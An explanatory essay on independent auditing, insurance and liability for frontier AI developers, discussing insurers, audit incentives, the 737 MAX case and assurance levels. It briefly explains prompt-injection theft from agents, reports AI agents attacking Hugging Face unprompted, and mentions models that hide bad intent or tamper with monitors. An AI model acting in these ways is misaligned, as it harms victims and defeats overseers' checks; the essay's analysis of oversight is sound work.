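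An AI audit could have a similar effect because much of its cost is the same for a small company as for a large one. A $2 million audit would cost less than 0.01 per cent of annual revenue for a company that brings in $30 billion, but a fifth for one that brings in $10 million. Illinois's law exempts smaller developers, so it gives large ones no obvious advantage, though it does create work for auditors.

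Companies can still influence rules by helping to write them. In October 2026, Anthropic's head of federal affairs confirmed that the company had drafted a federal AI safety bill and shared it with a few congressional offices, because policymakers wanted to see its proposals as a draft bill. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects to the bill's terms and to the decision to circulate it. Legislators often need a company's expertise, but they should expect a bill it drafts to favor its own interests.

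### Profiting from alarm

Some critics go further and say that the warnings are a way to make money. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were warning about their own models while preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors may take a warning as a sign that a product is powerful and its maker is responsible. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, dismissed calls for a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Senator Bernie Moreno accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of being alarmist before the company's share sale, according to Stan's *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (2026).

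Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, makes a narrower criticism. She told the Associated Press that talk of human extinction draws attention away from existing dangers, such as military AI systems that are killing people. She could be right even if the warnings are true and sincere.

Safety organisations also have an incentive to raise alarm about AI. A research group that concluded AI was safe would struggle to explain why donors such as Coefficient Giving should keep funding it. But METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the risk from particular models was low.

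In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) answers the charge against the companies by citing people who had nothing to gain. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

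This evidence makes it very unlikely that AI companies invented the fear to sell shares. But a sincere belief can also be good for business, and the evidence doesn't show that the companies ignore their own interests when they decide which dangers to discuss and when.

A warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it. Hartford Steam Boiler earned more when owners feared explosions, but boilers did explode. People who play down a danger can also have a financial interest. Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. A financial interest on either side is a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker's word.

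### Did safety-minded founders speed up the race?

OpenAI's founders said in 2015 that they wanted AI to benefit humanity, and the people who left to start Anthropic in 2021 wanted to put more emphasis on safety. Both companies became leading competitors in the race that many of these founders feared. In a 2017 interview that Alexander quotes, Amodei worried about an arms race and hoped that AI companies could cooperate. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, joined others in publicly stating that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first" (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026).

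The usual defence is that others would have built these systems anyway, so it is better to have cautious people among the leaders. Christiano gives some support for the first claim, pointing out that language researchers at Google with no connection to safety work invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. But his critic replied that when ChatGPT came out, more than two years after GPT-3, Anthropic was the only other lab focused on making AI more capable that had set up its own RLHF system, and many of the same people worked there. If the critic is right, OpenAI probably made chatbots arrive sooner, though it is unclear by how much.

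Anthropic can point to practices that a less cautious company might not have started, such as letting METR work inside it and publish criticism. But when Amodei called for slower progress, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, by METR's estimate. Its influence on safety has to be large to make up for the competition it adds.

### What evidence would separate the views

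Researchers can't rerun history without OpenAI, but some of the narrower disagreements are testable.

| Question | Evidence of restraint | Evidence of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Do safeguards reduce total harm? | Companies delay launches after bad test results, and incidents fall | Companies give agents more freedom after adding safeguards, and incidents rise |
| Does a safety method add to general ability? | It makes a model safer without making it more capable | It makes the same model more capable but hardly any safer |
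| Do audit rules protect large developers? | Small developers keep or increase their share of the market | Large developers gain share and lobby to extend audits to small ones |
| Do warnings follow the evidence? | Organisations lower their estimates of risk after reassuring results | Warnings become stronger before share sales or fundraising, whatever the tests show |

These comparisons need records that companies mostly keep private, such as why they delayed a launch or when they gave an agent more access. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. To judge whether this was restraint, outsiders would need to know what caused the pause, what OpenAI changed before training resumed, and whether it then tried to make up the lost time.

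## Can insurers do the checking?

A company can refuse to tell outsiders why it delayed a launch or how much freedom it gives its AI agents, but an insurer can ask for records of these decisions before it agrees to cover the company. The insurer has a financial reason to read them carefully because it pays for an accident, whereas an auditor that wrongly passes a dangerous AI system loses money only if somebody catches the mistake. The insurer also has a reason to keep watching, since its money stays at risk until the policy ends. Boiler and fire insurers had the same reasons to inspect.

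Insurance can also make a company careless, because the insurer will pay for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers therefore make a technology safer only if their checks and prices reduce risk by more than this carelessness adds.

### How a premium can pay for a safeguard

Suppose a company's AI agent has a 4 per cent chance each year of causing a $10 million loss by deleting a client's records, and a monitor that costs $100,000 a year would halve that chance. The monitor would cut the average loss from $400,000 a year to $200,000, so an uninsured company that expected to pay for the damage would buy it.

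Now suppose the company insures the whole loss. If the insurer charges every client $500,000, the monitor saves the company nothing. But if it charges each client 25 per cent more than that client's average loss, the premium is $500,000 without the monitor and $250,000 with it, which gives the company a reason to buy the monitor. The insurer must also check that the monitor is running. If an inspection adds $50,000 to the premium, the company still saves $100,000 overall.

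In this example, the company would have bought the monitor if it had no insurance, so the insurer has only made up for the loss of safety that its own coverage caused. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that insurers rarely make clients safer than they would have been uninsured, and that lawmakers who expect insurance to replace safety rules will be disappointed.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout, who works for the AI insurer AIUC, accepts that insurers often fail but argues that they can do better where companies already had another reason to be careless. One such reason is that a company can't pay for the harm it does. If the company in the example had only $2 million to lose, the monitor would save it an average of $40,000 a year, so it wouldn't spend $100,000 on it. It wouldn't buy full insurance either, because the policy and monitor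 would cost $350,000 a year and its own losses would average only $80,000. But if a law made it carry $10 million of cover, the insurer's discount would make the monitor worth buying.

Trout expects insurers to help most with catastrophes that harm bystanders. Customers already press companies to prevent accidents that would hurt the customers themselves.

### Losses too large to insure

A discount can't reflect losses that the policy doesn't cover. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, and a $200,000 safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent an average of $500,000 of harm a year. But if the policy pays at most $50 million, the insurer saves only $25,000 a year, and a company with another $100 million of its own to lose saves $50,000. Their combined savings of $75,000 are less than the safeguard costs, so neither has reason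 to pay for it. The victims would bear the other $850 million of a disaster.

Insurance also depends on clients having their accidents at different times. An insurer with 1,000 clients, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million loss, expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay more than $20 million less than once in 500 years. But if all the clients use the same AI model and one flaw causes all the losses, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is still $10 million, but an insurer with $50 million in reserve would look very profitable until the flaw appeared, then go bankrupt and leave most victims with little.

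*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI dangers with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found no product that publicly offered to cover the combined losses if one widely used model failed.

### What AI insurers sell

The policies on sale in 2026 mostly protect businesses against ordinary failures. The table draws on *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, and on Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*. Armilla sells policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's, the London insurance market.

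| Seller | What it covers | Role of testing | Highest limit per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re, since 2018 | An AI system that falls short of an agreed accuracy | Insurer and client agree on a measure and a target | Set by contract |
| Armilla, since 2025 | False answers, poor performance and breaches of regulations | Continuing assessments of the model's quality | $25 million |
| AIUC, since 2025 | Harm caused by AI agents | Certification under its own standard, with outside tests every quarter | $50 million |

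Testudo, another seller backed by Lloyd's, joined them in January 2026 and focuses on lawsuits, such as those over copyright. Older insurers have added AI to existing policies. AXA XL, for example, covers companies that build or run their own generative AI, which are easier to inspect, but not those that only use a service such as ChatGPT.

Testing seems to affect who can buy insurance more than what they pay. AIUC requires certification, and Armilla's underwriters can use more than 500 evaluations of AI systems, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. But premiums are usually private, so outsiders can't see how much a good result lowers the price.

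Insurers still have much to improve in how they price AI risks, even well-understood ones. For example, an attacker can use prompt injection (hidden instructions) to steal from an AI agent that can read private data, read material from strangers and send messages outside the company. The company can prevent this by removing any one of the three abilities, but Leung and colleagues found that none of the products they studied appeared to price this choice directly.

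The firm that does the testing may also not be the one that pays the claims. Armilla, AIUC and Testudo are managing agents, which choose clients and set terms on behalf of the insurers that do pay. An agent that approves too many bad risks may lose its insurers' backing. But unless its commission falls when claims rise, it still has some of the hired auditor's incentive to be lenient.

Frontier developers need far more cover than these firms sell. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case and used its own money, according to CSIS.

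### Insurers that exclude AI

Most businesses' AI cover is accidental. Older policies for general liability, professional mistakes or cyberattacks don't mention AI, so they may cover some harm it causes. Insurers call this "silent AI". AIUC estimates that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI is silent, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. AIUC has a commercial interest in the estimate because it sells policies that cover AI explicitly, but its researchers wrote the report behind it with others from Anthropic and OpenAI.

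Insurers have begun to remove this accidental cover. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that since January 2026 they have been able to add a standard clause that excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI, and that regulators have approved over 80 per cent of requests. The applicants include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG. Some may never use the permission, and AIG says it has no current plans to.

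The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a company could lose coverage for a lawsuit that wrongly blamed AI. John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty", as Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. Brokers have an interest in keeping insurance on sale, but the July attack on Hugging Face suggests that Doyle is right about the confusion. Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* points out that most cyber policies require a human attacker or malicious code that a human deployed. OpenAI's agents attacked without anyone telling them to, so these policies might not cover a similar attack.

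Exclusions may slow the use of AI, but they do little to make it safer, because careful and careless companies both lose their cover and neither can get it back by installing a monitor.

### The proposal to require insurance

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, wants the law to require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. In AI Frontiers, he presents this as an alternative to independent verification organisations (IVOs) that developers choose and pay. The government would set the minimum cover and make sure insurers could pay claims. Insurers would judge the models, using their own experts or outside evaluators. An evaluator such as METR could then do much the same work as now, but for a client that loses money if the evaluator's report is wrong.

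Each policy would last a year and cover the whole company, so the insurer wouldn't have to write a new one for every model. The insurer would reassess the developer after a major change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights. Insurers would charge more when they couldn't tell how dangerous a system was, which would give developers a reason to give evaluators access. Insurers would also have to disclose their assessments and would be liable for false ones.

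The proposal works only if courts make developers pay for harm, because an insurer that expects no claims has nothing to gain from checking. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, made this point to California's advisers, who had suggested that insurance alone might be enough. Contracts already remove some of this liability. For example, OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees paid over the previous twelve months, with exceptions such as copyright claims. Those terms don't bind bystanders, but a bystander still has to persuade a court that the developer was at fault.

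Insurers also have few past losses to base prices on. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that only use AI barely appear. The losses also vary widely in size. Air Canada had to pay a customer 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot gave wrong information, while criminals stole $25 million from the engineering firm Arup by using AI to imitate its executives.

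Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had much experience of accidents, and that they can charge more when they are unsure of the risk. This shows that insurers can set a price, but not that the price will reward the right precautions. If an insurer can't tell which of two developers is safer, it will charge both of them a high premium, and neither will have a reason to improve.

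Competition may push the premium too low. Suppose a developer's true average loss is $10 million a year, and five insurers estimate it at $6 million, $8 million, $10 million, $12 million and $14 million. The insurer with the lowest estimate offers the cheapest policy and wins the client. Weil expects such an insurer to learn from its losses, which is plausible for frequent accidents. But an insurer that underestimates the risk of a once-in-50-years disaster could undercut more careful rivals for decades.

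Frontier developers may also be richer than their insurers. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in $50 million, AIUC's highest limit, in about 15 hours. A discount on such a policy wouldn't change how it trains a model. The company could also insure itself through a captive, an insurance company it owns, and no outsider would have money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored this. Trout would therefore forbid developers to meet the insurance requirement with a captive alone, and would aim it at catastrophes instead of routine losses. A single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, would cover them all. Without rivals, it wouldn't need to lower its standards to win clients.

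### Did cyber insurance improve security?

American officials once hoped that insurers would improve computer security. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. It expected insurers to use their claims records to learn which precautions worked and then offer discounts to clients that took them.

The cyber insurance market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, conclude that it did little for security. Insurers relied mainly on questionnaires that asked, for example, whether a company used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). A company could truthfully answer yes while leaving some old accounts unprotected. Most insurers set prices by the client's revenue and industry, so better security seldom lowered the premium. Insurers also had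 poor data, and a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised them.

Some insurers had a reason not to investigate. If an insurer wrote a detailed report on a client's data breach, people suing the client might obtain it. Insurers also paid many clients' ransoms, which may have encouraged more attacks.

Schwarcz and Wolff base their argument mainly on how insurers set prices and assessed clients, rather than on a comparison of break-ins at similar insured and uninsured companies. Some insurers did require particular safeguards, and those requirements may have prevented attacks. CSIS does not quite reconcile the two sides of the dispute. It says insurers' requirements determined how companies protected their computers, but later accepts that insurers priced cyber risks without making clients reduce them. It concludes that AI insurers need licensed verifiers to tell them what clients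 are doing. Fathom, which promotes such verifiers, paid for the CSIS report.

A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI argues that insurers want safer clients because lower premiums attract customers and fewer claims raise profits. Cyber insurers had the same incentives, but they lacked a cheap way to see what a client was doing, and a rival could always save money by not checking.

Insurers of frontier developers might do better because they would have a few very large clients. An insurer can't spend $50,000 inspecting a shop that pays a $5,000 premium, but it could spend $500,000 inspecting a developer that pays $50 million, which is 1 per cent of the premium. It would still need to see the developer's secrets and have people who understood them.

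### What the nuclear industry does about the largest losses

Since 1957, the United States has used the Price-Anderson Act to deal with the largest nuclear losses. Private insurers wouldn't cover the full cost of a reactor accident, so Congress limited what a plant's owner could owe the public. The owner must buy $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors share the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor, or roughly $15 billion across about 95 reactors. Congress would decide how to compensate victims for anything beyond that.

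Sharing the cost gives owners a reason to care about one another's plants, but less reason to care about their own. If an accident cost $10 billion, insurers would pay the first $500 million and every owner would pay $100 million for each of its reactors. The owner of the reactor that failed would pay the same rate as the others, although it would also lose a plant.

The Act's effect on safety is hard to judge. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the Three Mile Island accident, and the owners have not yet had to share the cost of any accident. Nuclear companies began inspecting one another after Three Mile Island, but the Act may not be the reason, because they also feared that another accident would close the whole industry, and federal inspectors were watching them.

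Several proposals adapt the Act to AI. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a plan to make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that the responsible company couldn't pay for. If only six developers split the excess equally, each would owe a much larger share than a reactor's owner would. According to CSIS, AIUC and its co-authors suggest about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a summary of their report, adds that governments may have to support the largest claims.

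An AI pool would have more trouble than a nuclear pool deciding what counts as an accident. Reactors are at known sites, and one regulator oversees them. A faulty AI model could cause small losses at thousands of businesses, and lawyers could dispute whether these were one catastrophe or many separate mistakes. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether a 2017 cyberattack was an act of war, with $1.4 billion at stake.

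AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, through which investors could supply some of the money. A developer would pay investors a regular fee, and a separate company would hold the investors' money in safe assets. If a catastrophe met the bond's definition, the investors would lose some or all of that money. Because the money would already be set aside, the bond couldn't fail in the way an overstretched insurer might, though its payout would still be limited.

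No pool could pay for the worst cases. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, about a thousand times what nuclear owners and their insurers would provide, so Weil wants courts to punish near misses. If a developer's carelessness had created a 1 per cent chance of a $100 billion disaster, a court could fine it $1 billion even though the disaster didn't happen. The developer would pay for the danger while it still had the money, but a judge would have to accept an estimate of the probability.

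Weil also argues that precautions that prevent insurable losses, such as better containment of AI agents during tests, reduce the chance of catastrophe too. This is probably true of break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. It is less likely to be true of a model that behaves well in small matters and waits for a chance to do something worse, because insurers would have no claims to learn from.

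## Which arrangements make outside checks work?

An insurer wants an accurate check because it pays if the check is wrong. Lawmakers can improve other checkers' incentives by changing who chooses them, who pays them and who checks their work. In the auditor's calculation from earlier, neutral assignment and pooled payment reduce the profit an auditor protects by giving a false pass. Repeat checks raise the chance of getting caught, and liability increases the loss if that happens. Public inspectors and uninvited researchers have no fees from the company to protect.

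Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in finance, food, health care, transport and other fields, then reviewed research on which features matter. Every system gave auditors access to confidential information, and wherever companies chose and paid their own auditors, someone accredited them. AI auditors in 2022 often struggled to get access, and nobody had agreed on who was qualified. If a company selects its auditor, pays it and decides what it may examine, the audit may be no better than one by the company's own staff. The review is selective, and they warn that some features may work only in combination. For example, access may matter only if the auditor is also independent.

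### Choosing and paying the auditor

If a neutral body assigns auditors, a company can't choose a lenient one. Random assignment was part of the package of reforms that worked in Gujarat, and Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors or that a central fund pay them. The main drawback is that a developer must show its secrets to people it didn't choose. The assigning body also has to know which auditors are suited to which job, since a team good at testing for biological risks may be poor at testing for hacking.

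Moving auditors between companies also has a drawback, because each new team must learn how the company works. One study that Raji and colleagues cite found few benefits when accounting firms changed the partner in charge of an audit. But clients corrected more of their past accounts in the first two years after a change, which suggests that new partners noticed some old mistakes.

Companies and their auditors may also resist assignment. In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to have a board assign credit raters to certain securities, so that issuers couldn't choose the most generous rater. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea first, and the SEC never set up the board.

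Assessors paid from a pooled levy on developers need not fear losing a client's fee. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess. Even a levy of 0.01 per cent on a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue would raise $3 million a year, enough for several audits lasting months each at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate. Somebody would have to run the fund and resist pressure from the companies that pay into it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a neutral organisation to accredit evaluators, fund them and protect their independence.

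The evidence for pooling alone is weaker than the evidence for the whole Gujarat package, and the audits of brands' suppliers suggested that who pays auditors may matter less than who chooses them. A levy also leaves the company in control of access. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1, the evaluators' independence standard, can't stop evaluators from being influenced by the prospect of future access. A legal right of access would address that problem more directly than a levy would.

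Brundage and colleagues wanted AI companies to make progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors. But the White House accord leaves its signatories to appoint their own auditors.

### Checking and punishing the auditor

Repeat checks, like those in Gujarat, expose auditors who invent results or do careless work. For AI, Brundage and colleagues suggest that a second auditor with the same access redo some audits. The developer would have to keep the exact version of the model and its records, and let the second auditor see them.

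AI auditors may need to be rechecked more often than Gujarat's were, because they have fewer clients. To keep an auditor with three equal clients honest, 33 per cent of false passes had to be detected, so a supervisor would have to redo at least about a third of the audits, even if rechecks never missed a false pass. With six developers and audits that cost $1 million each, three rechecks a year would cost about $3 million. The industry can afford this, but finding people to do the rechecks may be harder.

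Two honest auditors can disagree. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. A supervisor should therefore look for patterns, such as mistakes that nearly always favour the client, before punishing an auditor for a single disagreement.

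Accounting offers the best evidence on permanent supervision. In the earlier comparison of foreign auditors, those who could expect an inspection by the US oversight board reported more problems. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) found that share prices reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. The inspections reached different companies at different times, so the other reforms that followed Enron are unlikely to explain the result. However, the accuracy of the figures may not have improved as much as investors' trust in them.

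The accounting board keeps its criticism of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This gives firms a strong reason to fix them, but clients and investors never learn which firms had problems. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke accreditation. People who sell audits have also asked for supervision. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors that the White House accord requires, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that rules would protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones. Both writers' firms could gain from rules that exclude competitors, but Akerlof's theory supports the argument.

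Liability makes an auditor pay for harm it should have prevented. An AI auditor may earn $1 million from a developer whose model could cause $1 billion of damage, so it might sensibly refuse to audit the most dangerous systems, which most need checking. It might also fear that the developer would sue over an honest but damaging report. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose protecting auditors who follow good practice, but only if victims could still get compensation from someone.

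Courts have also made this threat of liability hard to predict. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland was approving its quality controls. Germany's highest civil court rejected a victim's claim against TÜV in 2017, but a Paris appeal court held the certifier liable in 2021. The scandal also supports unannounced inspections, because TÜV had announced its visits and PIP had hidden the evidence. European certifiers must now visit makers of medical devices without warning at least once every five years. Brundage and colleagues also cite evidence that financial audits improve when the lead auditor has to sign the report by name.

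### Researchers whom nobody invited

Even an honest auditor may examine only what the client requests or the law requires. Outsiders can look for other harms and publish their findings without the company's permission. For example, the 2018 study *Gender Shades* tested three companies' face-analysis programs. When Raji and Buolamwini retested them later that year, error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, still misclassified 31 and 23 per cent of these women. All five companies had similar technology available, so publicity from *Gender Shades* probably explains much of the difference.

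Outside researchers take legal risks. Raji and colleagues describe how Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to researchers at New York University, Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch, and Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society watchdogs. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers who test in good faith and report dangerous flaws responsibly. It would cost governments little, but companies would find it harder to stop a criminal who claimed to be a researcher. A company may also be unable to tell quickly whether a request for bomb-making instructions comes from a researcher testing its chatbot's filter.

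Researchers also need data that companies don't publish. The US standards agency NIST tests face-recognition programs through a special interface, so it can measure their errors without seeing how they work. Since October 2025, EU rules have let approved researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines. Raji and colleagues think limiting access to academics would be too narrow, because academics favour questions new to their field, while journalists, law firms and campaign groups may investigate harms that matter more to the people affected.

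### Public inspectors or private auditors?

Governments can also do the checking themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine audit systems to see when governments do this. Eight are American and cover civil aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial products and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and military contractors. The ninth is the EU's system for large online platforms. For each system, the paper records who writes the tests, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

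Their resulting advice for AI has three steps:

1. **Ask how critical the audit is.** It is more critical if an accident could badly harm outsiders, experts are unsure of the risks, the evidence is secret or the company's claims are expensive to verify. Critical audits need a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints.
2. **Ask who can do the work efficiently.** This depends on who has the staff, skills and access, or could acquire them. Private firms become more useful as the number of audits grows.
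3. **Choose the auditor that fits both answers.**

Radio devices can do little harm and standard tests exist for them, so private auditors do most of the checks and a public body supervises. Public inspectors do much more of the checking in nuclear cybersecurity, because it is critical and involves few companies. For AI, Stein and colleagues would have public bodies help test whether a model could assist with a weapon, since that may require secret information and access to the model's inner workings. Private firms could audit a developer's management and most of its security, and run simple tests through the same interface customers use.

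Public inspection on this scale would be expensive. The US employs about 1,800 people to audit aircraft safety and 1,200 to audit medical devices. Scaled to the $25 billion AI industry of 2024, the aircraft figure implies 600 to 900 people and the medical device figure 100 to 200. Stein and colleagues conclude that a large jurisdiction may need hundreds of people to inspect AI. Staffing at Britain's AI Security Institute is at the low end of that range, and staffing at the American centre, CAISI, is far below it.

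The study describes what governments do, and it assumes rather than tests that a system works well when its auditors suit the industry's risks. Some of its measures are crude, such as counting news search results to measure public concern about an industry. Government inspectors can be scarce or slow to notice trouble. Complaints can help them decide where to look. For example, complaints about American nursing homes predicted the results of later inspections. But people in poor neighbourhoods are less likely to report some kinds of problem, so inspectors who rely on complaints may neglect the people with the least influence.

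### When Boeing certified its own aircraft

Stein and colleagues rank civil aviation among the systems with the most public involvement, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied on Boeing's own employees for much of its work on the 737 MAX. The FAA had long let manufacturers' engineers check designs on its behalf. It used to appoint these engineers individually, and they reported to the FAA. From 2009, Boeing ran the programme, chose the engineers and had its managers supervise them. About 1,500 Boeing employees took part, overseen by an FAA office of about 45 people.

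The arrangement was practical because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone, and the FAA could not easily have hired enough people to replace them. The FAA was supposed to keep the riskiest questions for itself. But according to the Transportation Department's inspector general, it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing at first, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

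The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated it was too high. During development, Boeing made each push about four times as strong and extended the software to low speeds, where a single faulty sensor could set it off. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about this change, but key FAA engineers did not.

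At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of a test result that the agency needed, and none of them reported it. A House committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In a 2016 survey of Boeing's FAA representatives, 39 per cent of those who replied said they had perceived possible undue pressure. Faulty sensor readings later set off the software on two flights, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

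Delegation explains only part of the failure, because the FAA itself had some of the right information before the second crash. After the first crash, its own analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each representative, required manufacturers to tell the FAA more about safety-critical systems, and set penalties for managers who interfere with representatives. The FAA had already taken over the final check of each new MAX. In 2024 an expert review found that Boeing had made interference harder but that managers could still retaliate against representatives through pay and layoffs. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of a MAX in flight, though that was a failure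 of manufacturing rather than design approval. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume some final checks in alternate weeks.

Unlike Boeing's representatives, embedded evaluators at AI companies have the protection of not being employed by the company they evaluate. But no government office has the staff or authority to follow up on their findings, as the FAA could at Boeing.

### How much can an audit prove?

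Auditors also need a way to say how sure they are. Brundage and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for this. Its audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. They would examine the whole company, because an auditor who looked at only one part might test the best-behaved model while staff use a riskier one internally, or approve a chatbot whose filter the company loosens a week later. Safe parts can also become dangerous when a company combines them, and protecting the public product does little good if thieves can copy the model's weights from a research server.

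| Level | How the audit works | What the auditor could conclude | What it could still miss | Estimated cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months testing one system, with some private information | Standard tests found no sign of a particular danger | Abilities that need skill to bring out, and anything the company hides | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
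| 2, moderate | Months of tests, interviews and checks of records | The company ran its tests as described and followed its own release rules | Problems in areas not sampled, secret training runs and skilled fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Years of work with access to every model and decision | The company has done no large training run in secret | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitors | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
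| 4, very high | Several teams monitor constantly, inspect hardware and arrive unannounced | The company kept to agreed limits even if it tried to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

A high level means that the auditor is confident in its findings, even if it finds that a developer's safeguards are terrible. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 soon for the leading companies. Level 4 is meant for cases such as an arms-control agreement on AI between the United States and China, in which neither side would trust the other's claims.

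METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic seems to fall between levels 1 and 2. Its interviews and data on unreleased models go beyond a typical level 1 audit. But it examined only one question and relied on figures that Anthropic supplied, whereas a level 2 auditor would gather most of the important evidence directly. Level 3 requires an auditor who has the authority to examine any system or decision and is paid by somebody other than the company. No announced agreement gives an evaluator that authority.

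The dates for levels 3 and 4 are guesses. They assume that large investments begin soon, and they depend on technology that doesn't fully exist, such as tamper-proof records of how a company uses its computer chips. Several co-authors work for evaluators and other organisations that could earn money from deeper audits. But the paper lists what each level would miss, which makes it harder to sell a three-week test as proof that a company is safe.

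### What happens after a bad report

An accurate audit reduces harm only if someone acts on it. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes Bogen, of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), as saying outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". For example, a regulator could order a company to fix a flaw before releasing a model. New York City's hiring law does not require such fixes.

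The Center for Democracy and Technology argues that effective outside assessment requires eight conditions. It warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Bogen and colleagues also worry about capture and about audit rules that shield large companies from competitors. They note that industry proposals focus on catastrophes and may miss civil rights violations. If the rules cover only weapons and cyberattacks, even an independent, well-paid and supervised auditor might never look for discrimination.

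The FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, would place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Congress has not settled who would license and pay the auditors, or whether companies would have to fix what auditors find, according to Broadband Breakfast.

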